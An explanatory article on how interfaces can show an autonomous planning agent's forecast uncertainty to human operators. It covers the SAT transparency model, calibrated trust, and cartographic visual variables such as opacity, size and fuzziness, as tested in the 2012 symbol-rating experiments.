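# Showing an AI system's uncertainty in its forecasts: opacity, distance from centre, size and icon disorganisation

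## What an operator needs to know about an agent's forecast

An autonomous system that plans a task also has to forecast how the plan will turn out, and some of its forecasts are far less certain than others. Designers have tried to show this uncertainty on screen, for example by making the symbol for a doubtful forecast fainter, changing its size, moving it away from a centre, or scattering its parts.

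An operator might be defending a coastal military base with a team of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats when a suspicious boat approaches the shore. Planning software recommends Plan A, which sends a fast aircraft, over Plan B, which sends a slower ground vehicle. It estimates that the aircraft will arrive first, but that estimate depends on the wind, which the software cannot measure. If the screen showed only the two arrival times, the operator could not tell that the aircraft's was much less certain. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment built around choices of this kind, with a display that used translucent symbols for uncertain outcomes. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) gives the example of fast aircraft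 that wind might slow.

The planning software is an *agent*, meaning software or a robot that plans and acts with some autonomy under a person's supervision. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a military agent as having clear objectives, monitoring its surroundings and generating courses of action, while a human has the final say. That human, the *operator*, can accept the agent's plan, adjust it or choose another. This authority may have a time limit. For example, when a missile is incoming, an operator can override the automatic defences only up to a critical moment, after which they act by themselves. A *projection* is the agent's forecast of what will happen if its plan goes ahead, such as the arrival time, fuel use or chance of success.

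### The SAT model and the place of uncertainty

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed what the screen should show besides the plan, and much of the later military research adopted its proposal. The paper defines *agent transparency* as how well an interface lets the operator understand what the agent intends, how it reasons, how well it performs and what it plans to do next. Its Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model borrows its structure from Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next.

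Level 1 of the SAT model covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes, including the aircraft, its route and its target. Level 2 covers the reasoning and constraints behind the proposal, for instance that the agent ranked speed above sensor coverage. Level 3 covers the agent's projections, including predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) treats these levels as independent, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another. An operator in a hurry may therefore manage well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

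Uncertainty belongs to level 3 because a projection depends on events that have not happened yet and conditions that nobody has measured. A forecast of an arrival time is incomplete without its uncertainty. Cha and colleagues present the inclusion of uncertainty as a step beyond Endsley's original account. They argue for it on the practical grounds that operators who know an agent's constraints and predicted outcomes can anticipate trouble and keep their own plans flexible.

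The placement is convenient, but it groups together several doubts that call for different responses. Some concern the present. The agent may lack data on the condition of a road near the gate, or its last weather report may be hours old. Others concern the predicted outcome. Even a perfect reading of the wind now would not establish what the wind will do while the aircraft is in the air. Still others concern the agent's reliability, meaning how often its advice turns out to be right. Chen and colleagues also put reliability, likelihood of error and past performance in level 3.

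An operator can often settle a doubt about the road by sending a vehicle to look. The wind fifteen minutes from now can't be checked that way, so it makes sense to leave a margin or prefer the plan whose arrival time varies less. If the agent has a poor record, the operator has reason to check everything it produces, including forecasts it presents as certain. A single figure can obscure all three sources of uncertainty. In an example from Cha and colleagues, a car's navigation app calculates the arrival time using assumptions about road conditions and speed limits, but the driver sees only the time and not the chance that it is wrong.

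### Calibrated trust

Operators act on how reliable they think an agent is, rather than directly on its actual reliability. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability, and its standard treatment is Lee and See's review, *Trust in Automation* (2004). Poorly calibrated trust leads either to *misuse*, which is relying on automation when one should not, or to *disuse*, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Chen and colleagues connect misuse with complacency, which leads operators to overlook a problem because no alert came, or to follow the agent despite evidence that it is wrong. They think disuse most often results from too many false alarms.

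They then combine the quality of the advice with the operator's response, and match each combination to a term from signal detection theory, the standard framework for scoring yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty.

| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Outcome | State of trust | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
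| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses well | Correct rejection | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it but chooses badly | Error | Error | Error |

If the air over the base is calm, Plan A is better. Accepting it is proper use, and choosing Plan B is disuse, which wastes time because the ground vehicle is slower. If a headwind will delay the aircraft until after the ground vehicle could have arrived, switching to Plan B is a correct rejection (labelled "proper disuse" in the 2014 report), and staying with Plan A is misuse of the agent. The last row covers an operator who rightly doubts Plan A but replaces it with something no better.

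Proper use and correct rejection have to be measured separately. If an agent is right five times in eight, an operator who accepts every recommendation scores 100 per cent on proper use and zero on correct rejection, and still makes the right choice 62.5 per cent of the time without judging any of the forecasts. A display that merely made operators more compliant would also raise proper use, and would look successful if that were the only measure.

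Lee and See grant that reliance is usually a matter of degree, and that they treat it as either on or off to keep the discussion manageable. The scheme also requires someone to judge whether the advice was right, which is difficult when forecasts are uncertain. Experimenters can do this because they write the scenarios. In the field, a gust might delay the aircraft even though it had nine chances in ten of arriving first. The operator who accepted Plan A would have decided well, but anyone judging the decision by its result would call it misuse. Luck evens out over many decisions, but a single mission gives little evidence either way.

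Chen and colleagues expect transparency to match operators' trust to the agent's reliability, not always to raise it. They predict low trust in an unreliable agent, moderate trust in a fairly reliable one and high trust in one that never errs. If the interface shows that an agent is unreliable, trust should fall. Higher trust scores on a questionnaire after a redesign are therefore poor evidence that the redesign worked, because the agent may not deserve that trust. Barnes and colleagues note that researchers can measure trust as an attitude, by asking people, or as behaviour, by counting misuse and disuse; the two measures may not change together.

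*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* makes the apparently contrary claim that showing uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable agent, because operators come to trust it to indicate when it may be wrong. The two positions are compatible because trust in a single forecast is different from trust in the agent's warnings. A faint aircraft symbol should make the operator rely less on that aircraft's predicted arrival time. If forecasts shown with faint symbols are wrong more often than those shown with solid ones, the operator also learns that the solid ones are worth relying on. This depends on the agent's warnings being accurate, since if the symbols faded at random, the operator would do better to ignore the fading.

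### Changing the mark or adding to it

A *visual variable* is a property of a mark, such as size or lightness, that a designer can vary to carry information. The French cartographer Jacques Bertin made the classic attempt to classify them. Some, including hue and size, register before the viewer attends to the mark, which is much of their appeal on a crowded map. To show uncertainty, Chen and colleagues took four properties from a 2012 study in which the geographer Alan MacEachren and colleagues had people rate how logical various symbols looked. The four are opacity, distance from centre, size and icon disorganisation (the report's term). *Opacity* is how much a mark hides what is beneath it. Designers often call this transparency, but that word is best kept here for the transparency of the agent.

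All four methods show uncertainty by changing the aircraft's symbol, which is already on the map. The alternative is to leave the symbol unchanged and add something next to it, such as an error bar, a percentage or a line of text. Chen and colleagues mention wide margins around a projected path as a way to show that the agent may not follow it exactly. Cha and colleagues describe an air traffic display with red circles around aircraft whose position was uncertain, and another with a box around the aircraft that turned blue if the aircraft was early and magenta if it was late.

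A change to the aircraft's symbol takes up no extra room, and the operator can hardly look at the aircraft without seeing it, but it is vague. In one later version of the vehicle-planning display, a less opaque symbol meant that the agent was uncertain about the vehicle's capabilities or about its timing, and the operator could not tell which from the symbol alone. A margin around a path shows where the error lies and roughly how large it is, and the blue and magenta box shows its direction. However, these added marks clutter the map, and the clutter gets worse with every vehicle.

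A display also has a limited number of visual variables. Chen and colleagues reproduce a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which opacity shows how well a vehicle suits the mission and size shows how soon it can reach the target. If the designer also used opacity or size to show uncertainty, the operator could read a faint or small symbol in two ways.

### The case against bare probabilities

Printing "0.95" beside Plan A would be simpler than any of this. Designers who advise against it point first to how badly people read probabilities near the ends of the scale. Odds make the trouble visible. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds in favour are

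odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Raising a forecast probability of success from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the odds only a little, from 1:1 to about 1.22:1. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by more than five, from 19:1 to 99:1. Although these last two probabilities look almost alike, the operator would lose one mission in twenty at 0.95 and one in a hundred at 0.99.

This is a better argument against the probability scale than against numbers in general, because writing 95 and 99 per cent as odds of 19 to 1 and 99 to 1 makes the gap obvious. Opacity would not help if designers simply copied the probability scale, since an aircraft drawn at 95 per cent opacity looks much the same as one drawn at 99 per cent.

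There are stronger reasons not to show operators a numerical probability. An agent without wind data may be unable to calculate a sound probability, and any it does calculate may be out of date within minutes. People are also often unsure what a probability refers to. Cha and colleagues give the example of medical tests, whose results people misread because the test's error rates don't account for how rare the disease is. Similarly, an operator who sees only 0.9 next to Plan A could take it as the chance that the aircraft arrives on time, that the mission succeeds, or that the agent is right to prefer Plan A. Research they review also found that people made no better decisions with numerical probabilities than with phrases such as "somewhat likely", and sometimes made worse ones. One explanation is that people sort uncertainty into a handful of categories whatever the format. If so, two or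 three clearly different degrees of opacity may be about as useful to operators as a decimal.

According to Chen and colleagues, several experiments found that graphic displays of uncertainty made decisions more accurate, though not in every case, and the displays did not correct loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In an air traffic study that they cite, by Bass and colleagues (2013), colours and symbols that marked the spread of possible speeds and headings worked better than a single probability. Adding the projected paths did not significantly improve accuracy. The result supports pictures over a single number, but because the display added limits around a forecast, the study does not show whether fading the aircraft would have worked as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the literature does not settle the best way to show uncertainty, and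 they recommend special training for operators, especially with extreme values.

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, likewise warn that people struggle to interpret estimates of uncertainty, and they advise testing any display with its intended users. Such tests can measure whether the encoding looks sensible, whether people read it correctly, and whether it improves their decisions. MacEachren and colleagues' ratings of how logical a symbol looks address the first question. An operator may find faintness a natural sign of doubt and still, on a busy map, mistake a faint aircraft for one that is poorly suited to the mission. Even an operator who reads the fading correctly may send the aircraft regardless, or may start avoiding every faint vehicle, including those worth the risk. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers have to count how often operators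 accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

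## How cartographers arrived at a list of variables for uncertainty

The four properties that Chen and colleagues suggested for an aircraft's symbol came from a list that cartographers compiled between 1967 and 1995, mostly for maps unrelated to uncertainty. Bertin began the list in his book *Sémiologie graphique*. Roth (2015), in *Visual Variables*, traces Bertin's method to French linguistics, in which scholars broke a language into its basic units to compare it with others. Bertin broke maps down in the same way and found seven ways in which a mark can vary: location, size, shape, orientation, hue, colour value (how light or dark it is) and texture (how coarse its fill pattern is).

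In 1974 Joel Morrison added two more variables, colour saturation (from vivid to grey) and arrangement (from a regular grid of small marks to an irregular scatter).

The last variables added to the list were the first intended to show uncertainty. In *Visualizing Uncertain Information*, MacEachren (1992) proposed a variable called focus, which he credited to a seminar by David Woodward, and described four ways to use it. A designer could blur a symbol's edge, drawing the border between the United States and Canada as a sharp line and the one between Iraq and Kuwait as a broad smudge. The designer could also make the fill pattern inside an area less crisp, lay a fog over the map that thickened where the information was doubtful (a method from Michael Goodchild), or reduce the level of detail, for instance in a coastline. In *How Maps Work* (1995), MacEachren divided focus into fuzziness, resolution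 and opacity (which he called "transparency"), bringing the list to twelve variables.

The Army's four variables therefore have different origins. Size and distance from centre go back to Bertin, since distance from centre is a use of location, and icon disorganisation is Morrison's arrangement. Only opacity was added to the list as a way to show doubt. Even then, it took the form of a fog that hid the map and left the symbols unchanged, unlike a faint aircraft, where the symbol itself fades.

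### What a symbol stands for and what people take it to mean

Bertin's approach drew on semiotics, the study of signs, which distinguishes between the symbol itself (the *sign-vehicle*), the thing or concept it represents (the *referent*) and the meaning it acquires (the *interpretant*). *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, by MacEachren, Roth and colleagues, uses these terms.

On the map of the coastal base, the sign-vehicle might be a half-opaque outline of an aircraft. Its referent is an aircraft whose arrival time the agent cannot forecast well. The interpretant depends on the operator, who ought to think "this one may be late". But many programs grey out unavailable commands, and an operator used to such menus might conclude that the aircraft cannot fly. The designer chooses the sign-vehicle but cannot control the interpretant, so a theory of which marks suit which information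 has to be tested against how people interpret the marks.

### Why uncertainty needs a variable with an order

Cartographers matched visual variables to data according to the data's level of measurement. *Symbolization and the Visual Variables* (White, 2017) defines these levels. Categorical (or nominal) data, such as types of vehicle, have no order. Ordinal data, such as low, moderate and high, have a ranking but no measured gaps. Numerical data, such as minutes of delay, have a ranking and measured gaps. Bertin graded each variable as acceptable or unacceptable for each level, and MacEachren's 1995 book used three grades: good, marginal and poor. The table shows the level that best suits each variable, following Roth and, for arrangement, White.

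| Variable | What changes | Added by | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Position of the mark | Bertin | Numerical |
| Size | Space the mark takes up | Bertin | Numerical |
| Colour value | Lightness or darkness | Bertin | Ordinal |
| Texture | Coarseness of the fill | Bertin | Disputed; only weakly ordered in MacEachren's view |
| Hue | Red, green, blue and so on | Bertin | Categorical |
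| Orientation | Angle of the mark | Bertin | Categorical |
| Shape | Outline | Bertin | Categorical |
| Colour saturation | Vividness or greyness | Morrison | Ordinal |
| Arrangement | Regularity of the small parts | Morrison | Categorical |
| Fuzziness | Sharpness or blur | MacEachren | Ordinal |
| Resolution | Level of detail | MacEachren | Ordinal |
| Opacity | How much the mark hides | MacEachren | Ordinal |

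Suppose a display sorts forecasts into three levels of certainty. If the designer uses green, purple and blue, the colours have no natural order, so an operator without a legend faces six possible rankings. With light, medium and dark grey, the operator can see that medium grey belongs in the middle, which leaves only two plausible rankings, depending on which end means "certain". A few hues in a familiar sequence, such as yellow, orange and red, can also show order, but most sets of hues cannot.

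Size conveys more than grey, because a viewer can estimate how much larger one circle is than another, although White notes that these estimates are often wrong.

These grades were predictions from the psychology of perception. In 1986 Jock Mackinlay built rules of this kind into a program that designed graphics automatically, which showed that a computer could apply them but not that readers would benefit. The grades also don't cover whether a variable suggests what is being ranked. A large aircraft symbol, for example, might mean a confident forecast, a doubtful one or a big aircraft. The grades could also mislead. White's account makes arrangement a variable for categories, which should rule it out for degrees of doubt, yet participants in the 2012 experiments found it acceptable.

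### Three components and nine types of uncertainty

As well as studying how to draw uncertainty, cartographers classified its types. *A Typology for Visualizing Uncertainty* (Thomson, Hetzler and colleagues, 2005) proposed general categories for people who analyse information, with examples from national security. *Visualizing geospatial information uncertainty* (MacEachren, Robinson and colleagues, 2005) extended the scheme to nine types. Each type can apply to space (where), time (when) or attribute (what or how much), which gives 27 combinations. The definitions below follow *Representing Uncertainty* (Kinkeldey and Senaratne, 2018), and the examples are mostly from the 2012 paper.

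| Type | Meaning | Space | Time | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or error | Gap between observation and reality | Coordinates of buildings | A day early or late | Counts |
| Precision | Exactness of a measurement | To 1 degree | Once per day | To the nearest 1,000 |
| Completeness | How much of the information is there | 20% cloud cover | 5 samples for 100 | 75% reporting |
| Consistency | Agreement between pieces of information | From or for a place | Five say Monday, two say Tuesday | Multiple classifiers |
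| Lineage | Route the information has taken | Number of input sources | Number of steps | Transformations |
| Currency | Time from the event to the use of the information | Age of maps | Present time minus time of information | Census data |
| Credibility | Reliability of the source | Knowledge of the place | Reliability of the model | Analyst or informant |
| Subjectivity | Amount of human judgement | Local or outsider | Expert or trainee | Fact or guess |
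| Interrelatedness | Independence from other information | Closeness in space | Closeness in time | Same author |

An agent's forecast of when the aircraft will arrive belongs in the time column, but its uncertainty can fall in several rows. A missing wind reading is a problem of completeness, and a reading from three hours ago is a problem of currency. A forecast to the nearest five minutes is less precise than one to the nearest minute, and two weather models that disagree raise a question of consistency. The agent's own record falls under credibility, where the example for time is the reliability of a model. Predictions of fuel use or the chance of success would go in the attribute column, and the aircraft's position along its route in the space column. Errors in one column can also affect another, since an agent that is wrong about the aircraft's position will probably be wrong about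 its arrival time.

Accuracy is hard to assess for a forecast because, unlike a building's coordinates, a predicted arrival time can't be checked until the aircraft has landed. When a decision is needed, the agent can only estimate its likely error, perhaps from earlier flights.

The scheme also has no obvious row for the gust that nobody could have predicted. All nine types describe the quality of information, and the gust would be a problem even if the information were perfect. MacEachren had made a similar point in 1992 with a census block in which every household responds truthfully and the enumerator makes no mistakes. The data would be of perfect quality, but you could still infer little about any one household's income from the block's average, because households vary. He preferred the word "uncertainty" to "quality" partly for this reason.

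Twenty-seven combinations are too many to display. The 2012 team kept accuracy and precision and grouped the other seven types as trustworthiness. There was some reason to single out accuracy, because Roth had found in an earlier case study of floodplain mapping that accuracy influenced decisions most, followed by precision and currency. Researchers have studied uncertainty about time much less. Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe (2014), in *How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?*, reviewed 44 user studies from 1992 onwards and found none that dealt with uncertainty about time alone.

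### Abstract and iconic symbols

Shades of grey can hardly distinguish a stale weather report from an imprecise one, but pictures might. An *iconic* symbol resembles what it represents or prompts a metaphor for it, as an hourglass does for time. An *abstract* symbol has an arbitrary link to its meaning. The simplest abstract symbols in the 2012 experiments were circles that differed in only one visual variable.

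MacEachren and colleagues predicted a trade-off between abstract and iconic symbols. Abstract symbols should be quicker to search and compare, because people can see the differences between them at a glance. For example, a patch of pale circles should immediately show an operator which side of the base has the less certain forecasts. Iconic symbols should be easier to match with a particular kind of uncertainty, but their extra visual detail should make them slower to take in, as with twenty small hourglasses holding varying amounts of sand.

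The prediction came from theory and general cartographic principles, and the 2012 experiments partly supported it. A faded aircraft is a compromise between iconic and abstract symbols. Its outline identifies the vehicle, and its fading shows the uncertainty. It should be quick to find, but viewers can't tell from the fading which kind of uncertainty it represents.

Ann Bisantz and colleagues (1999) tried something close to this compromise in an early experiment, which Kinkeldey and colleagues describe. Participants sorted symbols for friendly and hostile objects. The symbols showed six levels of uncertainty, becoming coarser as the object's identity became less certain. Participants could put both abstract and iconic versions in a suitable order. This is evidence that people can read degraded symbols as a scale, although sorting symbols is easier than noticing them during a mission.

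### The case for grey and the first tests

Saturation was the favourite variable for showing uncertainty before much testing had taken place. In 1992 MacEachren called it arguably the most logical choice and suggested pure hues for very certain information and grey for uncertain information. It appealed partly because a designer could make doubtful areas of a land-cover map greyer without changing the hues that distinguished forest from farmland. Greyer colours also suggested fog, which drains the colour from a landscape.

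MacEachren gave no data to support these suggestions or his other recommendations, which included size and colour value for uncertainty in numerical information and hue or shape for uncertainty in categories. He acknowledged this, writing that techniques were relatively easy to think up and that researchers should evaluate their effects before anyone put them into practice, particularly in public policy.

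In *Cartographic Guidelines on the Visualization of Attribute Accuracy*, Leitner and Buttenfield asked 68 participants to use on-screen maps to choose a site for a park, and then for an airport, in a region with many wetlands. One map showed wetlands as a single class, and another divided them into three classes. Six more maps marked each wetland as more or less certain, using colour value, saturation or texture. Each variable appeared on two maps, with its direction reversed between them, so higher saturation meant more certain on one and less certain on the other. A wetland counted as more certain if a second database of at least equal quality also recorded one there.

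For the park, the six maps differed significantly in how many correct choices people made with them. People made the most correct choices with the map on which *lighter* meant more certain. They did better with it than with the plain single-class map (p = 0.02, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the maps were equivalent) or the map on which darker meant more certain (p = 0.007). The darker map followed the usual advice of the time, but people made the fewest correct choices with it.

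Leitner and Buttenfield suggested that the usual advice might hold for paper, which reflects light, and reverse on a screen, which emits it. Dark patches may instead have helped people by standing out against the light background and drawing attention to the doubtful wetlands. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Later studies reviewed by Kinkeldey and colleagues found that people tend to match lighter colours with greater uncertainty, the opposite of the arrangement that worked best here, so the direction people expect may not be the one that helps them most.

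Saturation made almost no difference to correctness in either direction. People chose faster when pastel colours meant more certain (p = 0.03), the reverse of MacEachren's proposal. That result is weak evidence, because the six maps as a group did not differ significantly in speed, and with fifteen possible pairs to compare, chance could easily produce one such difference. A more reliable finding was that marking certainty did not slow people down, whereas dividing the wetlands into three classes did.

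Other early tests gave little support for using saturation. In 1992 Schweizer and Goodchild tested a colour scheme with 15 classes of data and 15 of uncertainty, and participants read the 225 combinations badly. That is stronger evidence against using so many classes than against any one variable. Drecki's 2002 study of land-cover maps is better evidence against saturation, since opacity worked better, although participants liked saturation. Sanyal and colleagues (2009) used vivid blue for low uncertainty and dull blue for high. They recommended the method even though it was not consistently more accurate than the alternatives across their tasks.

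MacEachren seemed to be right about the direction. When Bisantz and colleagues tested saturation in 2009, people had a slight tendency to treat more vivid colours as more certain. That is not much to rely on, and Kinkeldey and Senaratne point out that dull colours are also hard to tell apart. In the 2012 ratings, saturation was among the unacceptable variables.

The early experiments could not rank the whole list, because each compared a few variables using its own maps, tasks and measure of success.

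## The 2012 experiments that rated the variables

A fair comparison of the variables requires the same people to judge all of them by the same measure. *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, by MacEachren, Roth and colleagues, reports two linked experiments that came close to this. They tested eleven of the twelve variables on point symbols, small marks that each stand for one item. They left out resolution because it applies only to lines and images. In the first experiment, people rated how logical the symbols looked as signs of uncertainty. In the second, people used some of the best-rated symbols to compare two parts of a map.

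### How the ratings worked

Participants rated symbols in sets of three, running from certain to uncertain. For uncertainty in general, MacEachren and colleagues drew green circles that differed in only one variable. The set for colour value, for example, went from dark to light, with size and hue held constant. For distance from centre, which they call location, they moved a point away from the middle of a pair of cross-hairs. Tominski, Behrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Sets*, describe the middle as a known location, so the symbol shows how far the point is from it. The opacity set needed an extra feature underneath the symbol, because people can't judge how see-through a mark is with nothing behind it.

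The experiments tested each of the eleven variables in both directions, which made 22 sets. For example, in one set the dark circle meant certain and the light one uncertain, and in another set the meanings were reversed.

The researchers also wanted symbols for nine specific kinds of uncertainty, one for each combination of accuracy, precision or trustworthiness with space, time or attribute. They drew five abstract and five iconic sets for each kind, but the resulting 90 sets were too many to rate in one sitting. In a pilot study, 31 undergraduates at Penn State University rated them all, and the researchers kept the top three abstract and top three iconic sets for each kind. These 54 sets and the 22 general ones made a total of 76.

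The 72 people who rated the final sets were undergraduates majoring in geographic information science, graduate students researching it, and professionals in that and related fields. The researchers chose people who knew something about maps because the second experiment would involve map-like displays.

Raters always saw the general sets first, before the researchers explained accuracy, precision and trustworthiness, so they had to judge these sets by their own idea of uncertainty. The screen showed all the sets in a group together for ten seconds, then one at a time in random order, with each set's top symbol labelled "uncertain" and its bottom symbol labelled "certain". Raters gave each set an *intuitiveness rating* by clicking a number from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical). The seven buttons formed a half circle around the cursor so that every answer took equally long to reach.

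Only the two ends of the scale had labels, unlike the more familiar Likert scale, which labels every step and has a neutral point in the middle. This scale had no neutral point, so a rating of 4 did not mean "neither logical nor illogical". The researchers nevertheless later treated 4 as the line between acceptable and unacceptable variables.

### Which variables looked logical

The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the 22 general sets differed. The test ranks all the ratings from lowest to highest and measures whether some sets have more than their share of the high ranks. The resulting chi-square figure was 382.7. If the raters had seen no difference between the sets, it would probably have been near 21, its number of degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of sets), and would have exceeded 39 only about once in a hundred experiments.

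Chance can't explain a result that large, but the result doesn't show how the variables rank against each other. Half of the sets showed a variable running in the less popular direction, so the figure would have been large even if all eleven variables had looked equally logical in one direction and equally illogical in the other. The test also assumes that each rating came from a different person. The same 72 people rated every set, but that hardly matters with a figure this large.

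The ranking comes from the average ratings, which MacEachren and colleagues sorted into three bands.

| Variable | Average rating | What people accepted as less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzziness | Above 5 | More blurred |
| Distance from centre | Above 5 | Further from the centre |
| Colour value | Above 5 | Lighter |
| Arrangement | 4 to 5 | More disordered |
| Size | 4 to 5 | Smaller |
| Opacity | 4 to 5 | More obscured |
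| Saturation | Below 4 | Neither direction |
| Hue | Below 4 | Neither direction |
| Orientation | Below 4 | Neither direction |
| Shape | Below 4 | Neither direction |

The most common rating was 7, the highest possible, for fuzziness and distance from centre, and 5 or more for arrangement, size and opacity. The table has only ten rows because the researchers tested texture but did not assign it to a band in their written results. Texture appears only in their chart of all 76 sets.

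The researchers chose the cut-offs at 4 and 5 themselves, and they did not report tests between neighbouring variables. In their conclusion, fuzziness and distance from centre work "particularly well", colour value and arrangement are "rated highly", and size and opacity are "potentially usable". This grouping differs slightly from the one based on the cut-offs because it moves arrangement up to join colour value. Their averages falling on either side of 5 is therefore a poor reason to choose colour value over arrangement for a display. The larger gap between fuzziness and shape is a better basis for a choice.

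The ratings depended on direction for all six of the better variables. People who thought a pale circle was a reasonable sign of uncertainty did not think the same of a dark one. These ratings suggest that operators will find it illogical if a designer uses dark symbols to make doubtful forecasts stand out, even if the symbols draw their attention to the right place.

In the accepted direction for opacity, a symbol that obscured more of the map looked less certain, as with MacEachren's fog. An aircraft icon that fades as uncertainty grows does the opposite, because it hides less of the map. People may well find a fading aircraft logical too, but this rating is not evidence that they do.

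Opinions on opacity also varied widely, according to Kinkeldey and colleagues, whose review MacEachren co-wrote. An average of 4.5 could mean that everyone gave a 4 or a 5, or that half the raters gave a 7 and the other half a 2. The second case would be much worse for a display that every operator in a control room has to share.

Earlier writers had recommended saturation so often that MacEachren and colleagues tested it for uncertainty in general and for all nine particular kinds, but it was not rated best for any of them. Raters slightly preferred dull colours for uncertain information, the direction MacEachren had proposed in 1992. However, Kinkeldey and colleagues report that both directions scored close to the average for everything tested. That average included the backward sets, so it was not a demanding standard.

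People spent about the same time rating each general set, including the unpopular ones. The researchers took this to mean that the judgements were equally difficult.

### Symbols for particular kinds of uncertainty

Most of the 54 more specific sets scored above 5, better than the general sets. The researchers had expected this, since they had designed each specific set with a definite meaning in mind. But the comparison was uneven, because they had already dropped the worst 40% of the specific sets after a pilot study, while keeping all 22 general sets, including the backward ones.

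Iconic symbols averaged 5.13 on a seven-point scale, and abstract ones averaged 4.98. The difference was statistically significant, but with almost 2,000 ratings for each type, even a very small difference can be. Across the nine kinds of uncertainty, iconic symbols had a clear advantage only for accuracy in space, and abstract symbols scored slightly higher for three. People also generally took longer to rate the iconic symbols.

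MacEachren and colleagues offered three reasons why pictures had such a small advantage. People may find the kinds of uncertainty hard to grasp, in which case no picture would fit them well. The kinds may be clear but have no obvious visual equivalent. Or the drawings may have been poor, as the researchers admitted some were, such as a set that used a document's age to show how far to trust information about time.

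The results for time are the most relevant to forecasting when an aircraft will arrive. For accuracy in time, the top-rated abstract symbol was a line with an error bar, and the top-rated iconic one was an arrow with error bounds. However, ratings of the six symbol sets did not differ significantly for either accuracy in time (p = 0.63) or precision in time (p = 0.18). Raters found the candidates about equally logical, so these ratings give a designer little help in choosing a symbol for an uncertain arrival time. For trustworthiness in time, a sundial was clearly rated highest.

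Every set contained only drawings, so the ratings cannot show whether people would have preferred the label "arrival time uncertain" to any of them. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), people rated blurred and see-through symbols as natural signs of uncertainty but rated text as more intuitive than either.

### Comparing two regions of a map

For the second experiment, MacEachren and colleagues gave 30 people with a similar background a task that had right and wrong answers. The map showed two regions with nine symbols each, and participants had to click on the region whose information was less certain overall. An operator at a coastal base might face a similar problem if they had to decide which side had the less certain set of forecasts.

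The researchers used 20 symbol sets. Two of them, fuzziness and colour value, came from the general series. The other 18 were the best abstract and the best iconic set for each of the nine kinds of uncertainty, except that runners-up replaced two winners already in use elsewhere. Before every map, a legend showed the three symbols in order from uncertain to certain.

Each region contained one of four mixtures of symbols. The mixtures can be compared by giving 3 points to each of the most uncertain symbols, 2 to each middle one and 1 to each of the most certain.

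| Region | Most uncertain | Middle | Most certain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly uncertain | 7 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Moderately uncertain | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Moderately certain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Highly certain | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

For example, the first total is (7 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 24. The points are illustrative, and other values would give the same order as long as the most uncertain symbol scored highest and the most certain lowest.

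The four mixtures allow 16 pairings of a left and a right region. The researchers dropped the four pairings in which both regions had the same mixture, so that every map had a correct answer. Each person judged the other 12 pairings with each of 20 symbol sets, making 240 choices in all. On this scoring, the two regions differed by 4 points in half of the maps, by 8 points in a third, and by 12 points in a sixth, which should have been the easiest.

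People took an average of 3,148 milliseconds to compare regions of abstract symbols and 3,800 milliseconds for iconic ones, about a fifth longer. Across all nine kinds of uncertainty, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of symbol. The results support the speed advantage that the researchers had predicted for abstract symbols, but not the predicted trade-off with accuracy.

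Two-thirds of a second matters little to an operator who makes one such comparison an hour, but it could add up for someone who scans a crowded map all day. The experiment was too short to show whether it does.

Some individual results reversed the overall pattern. For precision in time, the winning symbols were a scale with ticks (abstract) and an hourglass (iconic), and people were both faster and more accurate with the iconic set. They were also faster with the iconic set for trustworthiness in time. For accuracy in space, they were faster and more accurate with the abstract set. The general advice to use abstract symbols for speed therefore fails in two of the three cases that concern time, which are the cases that would be relevant to a forecast of arrival.

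Accuracy and speed both varied significantly among the nine kinds of uncertainty, which MacEachren and colleagues called the clearest result of either experiment. They inferred that people were more comfortable judging some kinds than others, but the symbols are a more likely cause, because each kind had its own pair of symbol sets. Once the legend had shown which symbol was the least certain, participants could answer without thinking about whether the map concerned precision or trustworthiness.

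Fuzziness and colour value, the two variables from the general series, did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. Brus, Kučera and Popelka (2019), in *Intuitiveness of geospatial uncertainty visualizations*, say that participants in the experiment gave the most correct answers and decided fastest with these two. If so, the best-rated variables also worked well in use, at least among the few the researchers tried.

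Participants could answer every question correctly by counting only the most uncertain symbols, since the region with more of them (7, 4, 2 or 1) was always the less certain one. Being able to ignore the middle symbols made the task easier, but this method wouldn't work for an operator who has to tell a moderately doubtful forecast from a very doubtful one.

### From green circles to an aircraft symbol

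Chen and colleagues took four variables from this study. Distance from centre was in the top band of the ratings, and opacity, size and disordered arrangement were in the middle band. Chen and colleagues did not take fuzziness or colour value, the only two variables that the researchers carried over from the general series into the map task. The 2012 study's support for the Army's choice therefore comes almost entirely from ratings.

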